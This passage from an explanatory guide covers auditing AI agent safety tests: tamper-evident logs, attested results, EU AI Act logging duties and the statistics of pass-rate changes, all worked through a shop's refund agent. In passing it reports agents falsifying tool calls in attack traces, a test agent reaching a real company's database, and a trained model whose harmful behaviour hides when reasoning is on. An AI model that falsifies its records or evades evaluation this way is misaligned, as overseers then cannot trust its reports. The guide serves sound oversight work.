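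The shop therefore can't measure a new model's pass rate by replaying January's recorded responses. Once the new model makes a different tool call, the remaining responses no longer match its run, so the shop has to test it with live tools on a freshly reset database.

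## When a record can be trusted as an audit trail

Even a record with every field an auditor could want may not be trustworthy. The shop wrote the record of the coffee-grinder refund itself, keeps it on its own server, and wants it to look good. A log is any chronological list of events. It becomes an audit trail when an outsider can use it to check on the people who keep it. For that, it must be complete, with no relevant event missing. It must also have integrity, meaning that nobody can alter it later without leaving a sign. Finally, someone other than its keeper must have access to it, without the keeper choosing what to show.

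OpenAI's traces of the attack on Hugging Face met none of the three conditions, because most were incomplete, agents had falsified some tool calls, and OpenAI had chosen the first batch itself.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on a scale from 0 to 3:

- At level 0 (none), anyone who can open the file can change it unnoticed.
- At level 1 (append-only), the storage system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
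- At level 2 (hash-chained), each entry carries a hash that depends on the entry before it, so changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
- At level 3 (signed), the keeper also signs entries with a secret key, and a third party can check the signatures without relying on the original system.

Of the approaches to agent records that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two offered any protection of the cryptographic kind.

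The agent is a possible forger too, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify.

### A chain of three entries

A real hash function takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 1. The middle column shows the hashes for the three refund calls in the coffee-grinder run.

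| Entry | Original hash | Hash if the second refund becomes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund of $180, referred | 7 × 1 + 180 = 187 | 187 |
| 2. Refund of $90, permitted | 7 × 187 + 90 = 1399, so 399 | 7 × 187 + 10 = 1319, so 319 |
| 3. Refund of $90, permitted | 7 × 399 + 90 = 2883, so 883 | 7 × 319 + 90 = 2323, so 323 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second entry from $90 to $10. The two payments then add up to $100, the most the shop's policy allows on one order without approval. An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 319, but the log contains 399. If the employee also changes the 399 to 319, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 323 and the log contains 883. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every hash from the second entry to the end of the log.

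The toy function is easy to cheat because a second refund of $1,090 would also give 399. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that runs on a separate machine and rules on agents' tool calls, hashes the previous hash, a running number and the fields of the entry. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, including whether a number is missing, a link points to the wrong predecessor, or somebody altered the entry itself.

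### What a valid chain can hide

An auditor can conclude little more from a valid chain than that its entries fit together. The chain would still be valid if the harness had never logged the second payment, or if it had logged an approval that no employee gave.

Somebody could also delete the third entry, and the first two would still form a valid chain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Replaying reveals entries missing from the middle but not from the end. An employee who recomputes all the hashes also leaves an unbroken chain of 187, 319 and 323.

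Someone outside the shop who holds a copy of the last hash can detect a chain that has been shortened or rebuilt. If the shop emails the number 883 to its auditor on the evening of the test, a shortened chain ending in 399 won't match it, and neither will a rebuilt one ending in 323. The auditor doesn't need to see any traces to check this. Entries written since the last email can still be changed without detection, so the shop should send the hash often.

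*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists more formal ways to deposit a hash, including timestamping services, public transparency logs, and services such as OpenTimestamps that tie it to a blockchain. These methods establish that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not that it is true. The auditor's mailbox is probably good enough for the shop, provided the shop and the auditor don't collude.

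A signature alone doesn't stop the owner from rebuilding the chain, because the owner has the key and can sign 323 as easily as 883. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking the outputs of hosted models, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Signatures do help in combination with a deposit, because a shop that signed the 883 it sent can't later accuse the auditor of inventing the number. The scale from 0 to 3 is somewhat misleading here, since it would rank a signed chain without any outside copy above an unsigned chain whose last hash an auditor holds, even though the unsigned chain is better evidence if the owner is dishonest.

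Deposits and signatures can't show that the harness left out or made up events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The paper's general argument resembles the one about the missing approval field: if the harness omits a forbidden action, the signed entries and deposited hashes are the same as if the agent had never taken it.

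It is therefore easier to show that an agent broke a rule than to show that it broke none. An auditor can show a violation with one authentic entry and a complete list of what the agent had permission to do. To show that there were no violations, the auditor needs an independent record in which any violation would have appeared. For the shop's live agent, that could be the payment company's list of refunds and the mail server's log of sent messages.

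| Manipulation | Chain alone | Chain with its last hash deposited outside | Separate log kept by somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one entry | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Cutting off the end | Hidden | Detectable up to the last deposit | Detectable |
| Rebuilding the chain | Hidden | Detectable up to the last deposit | Detectable |
| Leaving out an event | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |
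| Recording a false event | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |

The last column assumes that the separate log covers the event in question. Many designs don't try to ensure this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agents' logs to a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Shah and Kathrotia concede that an attacker could steer an agent onto an unlogged channel.

### Approvals, waivers and the people responsible

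In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail for the whole life of a language model system, from the choice of training data to incidents after release. They motivate it with the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version was live, which prompts it used, and who had approved it. That information is typically stored in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

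Their trail puts human decisions in the same chain as technical events. A decision can be an approval, a waiver of a requirement, or a formal statement, such as one that the training data was properly licensed. The entry for each decision records who made it, the reason, the versions it covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

Suppose a later version of the refund agent fails 9% of its scenarios, although the shop's limit is 7%, and the trail contains these entries:

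1. On Monday, the harness records the result, 364 passes out of 400, with the versions of the model, system prompt and judge.
2. On Tuesday, the head of customer service waives the limit for two weeks because the provider is withdrawing the old model. The waiver has a condition that the agent may refund no more than $50 without approval.
3. On Wednesday, an engineer puts the new version into service with the usual limit of $100.

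With only the technical entries, an auditor would conclude that somebody ignored the test result. The waiver shows two separate failings, in that a manager accepted the risk and the engineer then left out the condition. The shop could also have a program enforce part of this. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sector-specific rule sets, such as one that requires an approval entry before any deployment entry.

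They also consider companies that won't share their logs. A model provider could publish a signed pointer to an entry in its own trail, giving the version number and a hash but not the content. The shop's trail could then refer to the provider's entry for a new safety classifier, and an auditor could later check that the provider hadn't rewritten that entry.

To show that audit trails are practical, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that logs training, evaluation and deployment events in a hash chain and gives managers a command for entering approvals and waivers. The library shows that such a trail takes little effort to build, but not that auditors get better answers from one. The researchers call for studies of how people use these trails, and they point out that a trail records the order of events but not their causes. A trail will also have a gap if a harness skips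 an event, or if a manager approves a release over the phone and forgets to enter it.

### What an attested test result proves

In hardware security, an attestation is a chip's signed record of the software it has loaded. The software runs in an enclave (or trusted execution environment), a sealed part of the computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to test a model for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other.

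1. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a hash of that software together with a fresh encryption key.
2. The developer checks the signature and sends the model's weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither can read what the other sent.
3. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result.
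4. The enclave sends the statement to a public log.

When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the weights against the hash in the log and returns each reply with a signed link to the test result. This would let outsiders connect a response to an evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found no such connection at any of the nine providers.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The enclave had limited memory, so Schnabl and colleagues first compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. On a test of general knowledge, however, it scored 51.4% instead of 58.9%, partly because the two set-ups also allowed inputs of different lengths. The protocol can certify that the compressed file came from the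 original but not that the two models behave alike, so a score for the compressed model may not apply to the full model a customer uses.

Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but according to its figures that is the factor for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. If a refund run takes 2,000 tokens, the shop's 400 scenarios would take five days in such an enclave but cost only about $46. Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost factor to fall to about 5 with graphics processors that support enclaves.

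An attested result is strong evidence that a particular model file, tested with particular code and questions, produced a particular score. It doesn't show that the score is meaningful, because a judge that misses split refunds will also miss them in an enclave. Attestation also doesn't stop a developer from running the test repeatedly and publishing the best result, unless the public log has to list every attempt. With 20 attempts, the January refund agent's best result would typically be 376 or 377 passes, compared with its average of 372, and the attestation for that result would still be genuine.

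The hashes help only a reader who knows what they stand for. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a company with secret code can prove that a program ran correctly without convincing anybody that it was the right program. It proposes that an auditor inspect the code and publish the findings with the code's hash. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the agency that awards the grants publishes the hashes of the approved model, prompt, scoring rules and software in advance, so that it can't redefine the correct configuration afterwards.

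Attestation can also cover policy decisions. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the enclave loads a public safety check and then the developer's private agent. The chip signs a hash of the check along with a commitment to the input and the response. With such a system, the shop could keep its agent private and still prove that it had used version 4 of its refund rule.

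All of this depends on trusting the company that makes the chip or runs the enclave service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. This weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection if the model provider controls the whole attestation system.

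Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, because they let a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that it carried out a computation. According to *FlashProve-Next*, existing proofs of full model runs cover a version of the model that computes with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, while the real one uses floating-point numbers. Rounding errors, which also make safety tests hard to repeat, can lead the two versions to pick different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof.

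Companies have hardly begun to use any of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that proving that the tested and deployed models are the same was one to four years away, and rated self-reported evaluations as giving "very little confidence" on their own. Ansari's *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that none of the vendors examined cryptographically signed their evaluation results.

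### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts the system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
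|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (a law firm's copy of the text) and the European Commission's *Article 26* require logs to be kept unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months can be too short.

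None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments took effect on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems on the market before their start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law on the product gives equivalent protection.

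The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the shop would have no duty to log under these articles. Even for high-risk systems, the articles concern the logs those systems generate and don't mention traces of earlier safety tests. They also don't require a hash chain, a signature or an outside copy, so a company could comply with a log at level 0.

Six months is also a short time to keep traces for an audit. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, in a run from January. If it had deleted every trace after six months, that evidence would have been gone.

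### The case for keeping less

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete traces. If each trace takes up one megabyte, a year of the shop's tests (4,800 runs) fits on a cheap memory stick. At that size, even the 481 million traces that Anthropic searched would cost less than $10,000 a month to store, at two cents per gigabyte. Long agent runs can take up much more space, but reading them is more expensive than storing them.

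Personal data is a better reason to limit what the record keeps. A customer's complaint may contain an address, a card number or an illness, and EU data protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. In tests, the shop can avoid most of this problem by inventing its customers, but a test agent may still reach real data by accident. When Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database during a test, the full trace would have included any rows that the tool returned.

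Some traces are dangerous to share because they contain working attack code or weapon instructions that the model wrote during a test. An evaluator may also want to keep its questions from the developer, who could train the model on them, and the developer wants to protect its weights and unreleased models.

Enclaves protect the secrets of both the auditor and the developer, but they make later audits harder. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the test code outputs a single overall result, and the enclave has no permanent storage. An auditor who later doubts the judge would have an authentic score but no traces to re-score. The test code could instead export encrypted traces and include their hash in the signed statement, with the auditor and the developer each holding part of the key.

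Zero-data-retention terms create a similar conflict. Under these terms, a model provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after it replies. This protects the shop's customers, and the shop can still keep its own traces. But nobody can check those traces against the provider's copy, which would have been the only record of the model calls that the shop couldn't edit.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text and contain as little personal content as possible. This is sensible for a record of approvals and deployments but risky for agent runs, where the verdict often depends on a retrieved passage or the exact wording of a tool result. Most proposed compromises therefore keep the chain of log entries separate from the text.

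In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each text but not the encrypted text itself, so it remains valid when the system erases the text at the end of the retention period. The system keeps the original entry and adds another to record the erasure. An auditor of the coffee-grinder run could then still see that the check had referred one call and permitted two, but could no longer read the outdated 60-day rule that the agent had relied on.

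An auditor can also use the hash of a withheld text to check a copy found elsewhere, such as the agent's email if a customer has kept it. But ordinary hashes are a poor way to hide short or predictable text. For example, anyone who has the hash of a seven-digit order number can hash all ten million possibilities in seconds and see which one matches. For such fields, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. They also suggest keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access. To compare a copy with a keyed hash, the auditor needs the key or the help of someone who has it.

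With tiered access, many people can read the metadata, but only a few can read the full traces. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every event and lets the keeper choose which individual events to disclose. The auditor can still see from the chain how many entries the keeper has withheld, and can ask for them. Ojewale and colleagues would also log each export of evidence, so that the readers' actions are recorded too.

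A fixed retention period is the simplest compromise, and the shop should set a different one for each type of material. It could erase the text of real conversations after six months, but it should keep tests with invented customers in full for as long as it publishes scores based on them. It should also stop deleting material as soon as somebody reports a fault that may affect the stored runs. The amended AI Act similarly lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to retain any data it needs to assess their compliance.

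## When a change in the pass rate is a change in the system

With complete and trustworthy records of both months, the shop can work out whether its agent became safer when passes rose from 372 to 384. Judging by the figures below, it probably didn't. The rise is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but most of it came from a more lenient judge, and severe failures increased.

### From two totals to 400 pairs

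Someone who has only the two totals must treat them as results from separate samples of scenarios. An early guide to statistics for language model tests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far the measured difference typically lies from the true one:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.93, p₂ = 0.96 and n = 400, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is the measured difference of 3.0 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.2 to 6.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the totals alone are compatible with no change.

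The shop has also stored the result of each scenario:

| | February: pass | February: fail |
|---|---|---|
| January: pass | 364 | 8 |
| January: fail | 20 | 8 |

McNemar's exact test for paired results uses only the 28 scenarios whose verdict changed. If neither the agent nor the judge had changed, each of these would be equally likely to go from fail to pass or from pass to fail. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would then be about 0.036. The paired 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

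The two methods disagree because the first one allows for the possibility that February's scenarios happened to be easier. They were the same 400 scenarios, and the ones that were hard in January tended to be hard in February. If failures in the two months were unrelated, only about one scenario would have failed both times, but eight did. The paired method subtracts this shared variation:

Var(difference) = (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/n

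Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the single results in each month (0.0651 and 0.0384), and C is the covariance between the two months' results (0.0172), which measures how much they rise and fall together. The standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction because it requires no extra runs, but it does require scenario-level results, which many published scores lack.

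*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives readers who have only totals a way to estimate the paired standard error. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired variance with one run per question was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of one of the two models. Using only January's total, this gives a standard error of 1.28 points for the shop's comparison, compared with the true paired figure of 1.31.

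The two conclusions differ less than they seem to. Both tests estimate the change at 3.0 points, and their p-values are close, at about 0.06 for the unpaired test and just below the usual 0.05 threshold for the paired test. More importantly, the paired result is evidence only that something changed, and it doesn't show whether the agent became safer or the judge became more lenient.

### How much of the rise came from the judge

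Suppose the shop switched to a newer judging model in February. To separate the effect of the new judge from the agent's, the shop runs both judges on the stored outputs from both months.

| Passes out of 400 | January's outputs | February's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| January's judge | 372 | 376 |
| February's judge | 382 | 384 |

February's judge passes 382 of January's outputs. The outputs are the same, so the increase from 372 to 382 comes entirely from the judge and accounts for 2.5 of the 3 points. Only the remaining 0.5 points, from 382 to 384, can be attributed to the agent.

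The shop can test this remainder in the same way. Suppose that under February's judge, nine scenarios improved and seven got worse. The exact paired test then gives a p-value of 0.80, and the 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from −1.5 to 2.5 points. This is no evidence that the agent improved, but it doesn't show that the agent stayed the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an equivalence bound to show how large a change the results can't rule out. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The shop's bound is 2.1 points in either direction. If the shop had decided beforehand that a change of less than 3 points doesn't matter, it could report that the agent's pass rate was practically unchanged.

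How much of the change is attributed to the agent depends on which judge the shop holds fixed. Under January's judge, the agent improved by four scenarios instead of two, and the change of judge accounts for the other eight. The two estimates differ because the judges' verdicts differ more on January's outputs than on February's. A more lenient judge adds fewer passes if the agent has stopped producing the borderline replies that only that judge would pass.

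Part of the change therefore comes from the interaction between the agent and the judge. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an interaction to instant coffee, which requires both powder and water, so any rule that credits the pleasure of drinking it to one ingredient is arbitrary.

The order can reverse the conclusion. If January's judge had passed only 370 of February's outputs, the agent would have scored two scenarios worse by the old standard and two better by the new one. Economists and health researchers face the same problem when they split a gap between two groups into two causes. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, split the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 sets of intensive-care data. With simple linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign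 of at least one of the two components in 27 of the sets, though the reversal was statistically significant in only two. They advise researchers to report the split in both directions.

The shop should do the same and, if the two directions disagree, have people read the outputs on which the judges differ. Averaging the two answers would hide the disagreement. The shop also should not just subtract 2.5 points from every later score. Zhang and Yang fitted a general correction from old scores to new ones, and it corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual items had shifted.

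### Changed verdicts behind a small net change

The net rise of 12 scenarios conceals 28 changed verdicts, or 7% of the total. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this share as a drift statistic:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions give different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining, or referring the request to a person. D can be high even when the pass rate hasn't changed. Abbas and colleagues note that a change may be an improvement, so a high value only identifies requests that somebody should inspect. D also doesn't count changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

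A value of 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unchanged system gives different answers when retested. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but 7 of the 18 verdicts changed. Kaplan reports that a comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

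The judge alone can cause much of this disagreement. In a pilot by Ayyagari, one judge's verdicts on the same stored answers differed in 6.4% of comparisons between two runs.

Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. Across 40 model configurations, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access than its task needs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A 3-point difference between two versions of one of those models would therefore have been within normal sampling variation, even with 180 questions in each sample.

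Between January and February, 28 of the refund agent's verdicts changed, more than the 12 or so that typically differ between two runs of the unchanged January agent. Part of this change came from the new judge, which changed 14 of January's verdicts when it re-scored the old outputs, 12 to pass and two to fail. When the new judge scored both months, only 16 verdicts differed. (14 and 16 add up to 30 instead of 28 because one scenario's verdict changed with the judge and changed back between the months.) If two runs of the February agent differ on about 14 scenarios under the same judge, those 16 changes look like ordinary variation.

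### Mild and severe failures

So far every scenario has counted equally. Suppose that 40 of the 400 could end in serious harm, such as a leaked customer list, while the other 360 involve smaller mistakes.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Mild scenarios passed | 334 of 360 (92.8%) | 350 of 360 (97.2%) |
| Severe scenarios passed | 38 of 40 (95.0%) | 34 of 40 (85.0%) |
| All scenarios passed | 372 of 400 (93.0%) | 384 of 400 (96.0%) |

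The pass rate rose because mild failures fell from 26 to 10, even though severe failures rose from two to six. If a severe failure is four times as bad as a mild one, the total harm was the same in both months, since 26 + 2 × 4 = 34 and 10 + 6 × 4 = 34. If it is more than four times as bad, the agent did more harm in February. A single pass rate counts mild and severe failures equally, a weighting few people would choose deliberately.

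Choosing a better ratio is difficult, and Abbas and colleagues argue that some harms can't defensibly be given a price. They would count an erroneous refund in money but set a separate limit on the probability of a severe harm, so that no number of successes could make up for exceeding it. They add that the limit should be met for each affected group, because an average can hide a much higher failure rate for some customers.

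The result on the severe scenarios is weak statistical evidence of a decline. A net loss of four scenarios gives an exact p-value of 0.125 if no severe scenarios improved, and a larger one if some did. The shop should still act on it at once, because the agent could leak more data while the shop waits for a significant result. Reading six traces takes about an hour and would show whether the agent really leaked data or the new judge is stricter about privacy.

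Li found a similar effect in a simulation of continuous monitoring. When quality fell slightly for one topic and one scoring criterion, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when it had an expensive judge check 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop with the same number of checks.

### More runs or more scenarios

The shop might want a more precise test before it makes its next comparison. It can run each scenario several times or write new scenarios, and which is better depends on where the variation comes from. For n scenarios with K runs each, the variance of the pass rate is

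Var(pass rate) = (B + W/K)/n

B is the variation between scenarios, measured as the variance of their pass probabilities. W is the variation within scenarios, measured as the average of p(1 − p) over those probabilities. More runs per scenario reduce only W's contribution to the uncertainty in the pass rate, while more scenarios reduce both contributions.

For January's agent, B is 0.0501 and W is 0.0150. Most of the variation is between scenarios, since 376 of the 400 always give the same result. More runs therefore do little to make an estimate of the agent's performance on *new* scenarios more precise. In Miller's example, where pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

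A comparison on the *same* scenarios is different because the variation between them largely cancels:

Var(difference) = (D_B + W₁/K + W₂/K)/n

D_B is the variance across scenarios of the true change, and it is zero if the agent hasn't changed. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for January's agent.

| Test | Pass rate on new scenarios | Difference between two tests of the unchanged agent |
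|---|---|---|
| 400 scenarios, 1 run each | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| 400 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.57 | 0.39 |

For a month-to-month comparison, running the old scenarios five times is as good as writing 1,600 new ones. Wang's measurements suggest that this is common, because in paired comparisons the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models typically need to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and many runs per question.

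If the shop runs each scenario five times, treating the results as 2,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.57 points for the pass rate, when the correct figure is 1.15. The same mistake is easy to make with scenarios that are variations on one idea, such as ten rewordings of the same planted sentence. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage.

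Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller shows that it can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which repetition does not remove. In one of his examples, this triples the variance that remains. A better judge may not help much either. In Kaplan's experiments, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

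The shop can also calculate in advance how large a test it needs. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of cases, with a 5% false alarm rate, it needs

n = 2.8² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the paired differences for single scenarios. With the 0.069 from January and February, a difference of 3 points requires about 600 scenarios. The shop's 400 can reliably detect only a difference of 3.7 points or more. Miller's example assumes a larger variance and arrives at 969 questions for the same 3 points. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500, and researchers often use a part of them, sometimes as few as 40 prompts.

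### Small groups and zero failures

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. In January, 38 of 40 severe scenarios passed, which gives an interval of 88.2% to 101.8%, even though a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples.

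Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval for the severe scenarios is 83.5% to 98.6% in January and 70.9% to 92.9% in February. A large total number of questions doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because they would analyse each type of task separately, and each type may have few questions.

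The usual interval fails completely when a test finds no failures, because its width is then zero. A better bound follows from asking which failure probability p would make a clean result unlikely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If all 40 severe scenarios had passed, the failure rate on similar scenarios could still have been as high as about 7.5%. If 400 scenarios all pass, this upper bound falls to 0.75%, and lowering it to one in 1,000 requires 3,000 scenarios that all pass. Running the same 40 scenarios 75 times each also gives 3,000 runs, but then the bound applies only to those 40. When a dashboard displays "100% safe" for a group of 20 scenarios, the failure rate on similar scenarios could still be almost 15%.

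### Twenty categories and a 64% chance of a false alarm

Splitting the results by severity was useful, so the shop may want to split them further, into 20 categories such as refunds, addresses and discounts. Suppose nothing has changed and it tests each category at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Somebody could then report a "significant decline in discount safety" in most months, and each report would look reasonable by itself.

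Holm's method is a common way to limit false alarms when a tester makes many comparisons. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies it to 40 comparisons. With 20 p-values, for example, the tester sorts them, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

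The drawback is that small categories can hardly ever trigger an alarm. If each category has 20 scenarios, the exact paired test needs at least six changed verdicts, all in the same direction, to fall below 0.05. The test would therefore give fewer false alarms than the 64% figure implies, but it would also miss most real changes. Passing the first step of Holm's method would require ten of the 20 verdicts to change in the same direction.

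The shop can avoid this problem by naming two or three critical categories before the test and reserving the strict analysis for them. A suspicious result in any other category is a reason to rerun that category's scenarios. A false alarm has about a 5% chance of recurring, while a real decline will usually recur.

Monthly testing also multiplies the comparisons, because a year of tests contains 66 pairs of months. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to several models on the same questions, with a single test of whether any of them differ. The shop could apply this test to its monthly versions before it looks for the month responsible. The mathematics is not new, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model results, states that all its methods are decades old.

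### How a pass threshold changes the trend

A pass threshold can exaggerate a change in scores or hide it. Suppose the judging model scores each reply from 1 to 10 and the shop counts 7 or more as a pass. If many replies score just below 7, a judge that scores half a point higher will raise the pass rate sharply. If the agent's replies get worse and their scores fall from 10 to 7, the pass rate stays the same.

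A second threshold appears when the shop runs each scenario five times and has to turn five results into one. For January's agent, the average number of scenarios passed would be:

| Rule for passing a scenario | Average passes out of 400 |
|---|---|
| All five runs pass | 361 |
| At least three runs pass | 372 |
| At least one run passes | 383 |

Merely changing from the second rule to the third would produce almost the whole rise from 372 to 384.

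The rule also affects how large a real improvement appears. If the pass rate on the 24 unstable scenarios rose from 50% to 80%, the average share of passing runs would rise by the equivalent of about 7 scenarios. The three-out-of-five rule would show a rise of about 11, and the one-out-of-five rule a rise of less than one. The shop should therefore use the average share of passing runs as its main figure. If it also reports a threshold, it should choose the rule before the test and not change it afterwards.

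### Whether a simple line is still useful as an alarm

A manager might object that routine work doesn't require any of this, because a simple line chart of monthly pass rates could show staff when to investigate, even if it couldn't show what caused a change.

The line is probably worth keeping as an alarm. Repeated runs of January's agent have a standard deviation of about 2.4 scenarios. If the shop raised an alarm whenever fewer than 365 scenarios passed, an unchanged system would trigger it less than once in 1,000 tests, while a serious fault in the harness or the model would probably trigger it at once. It doesn't matter whether the agent or the judge caused the alarm, because somebody will investigate which it was. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, also requires a drop to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size, so that staff don't investigate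 trivial declines.

But this alarm would not have gone off in February, because the pass rate rose while severe failures tripled. People rarely investigate good news, so a lenient judge can go unnoticed for months. The lack of an alarm is also poor evidence that nothing has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth.

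In a more worrying example from Kaplan's experiments, a small model that could reason before answering was trained on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the same model trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. The gap grew to 30 points when reasoning was switched off. A monthly test with reasoning switched on would have shown almost no change.

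The shop can therefore use the line to decide when to investigate, but not to claim that the agent has become safer. Investigating a false alarm takes a few hours, but the shop might raise the agent's refund limit if it wrongly concluded that the agent was safer.

### What a chart should display

The shop can keep its line and add the information that a reader needs to interpret it:

- Each point should have an interval and state the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario.
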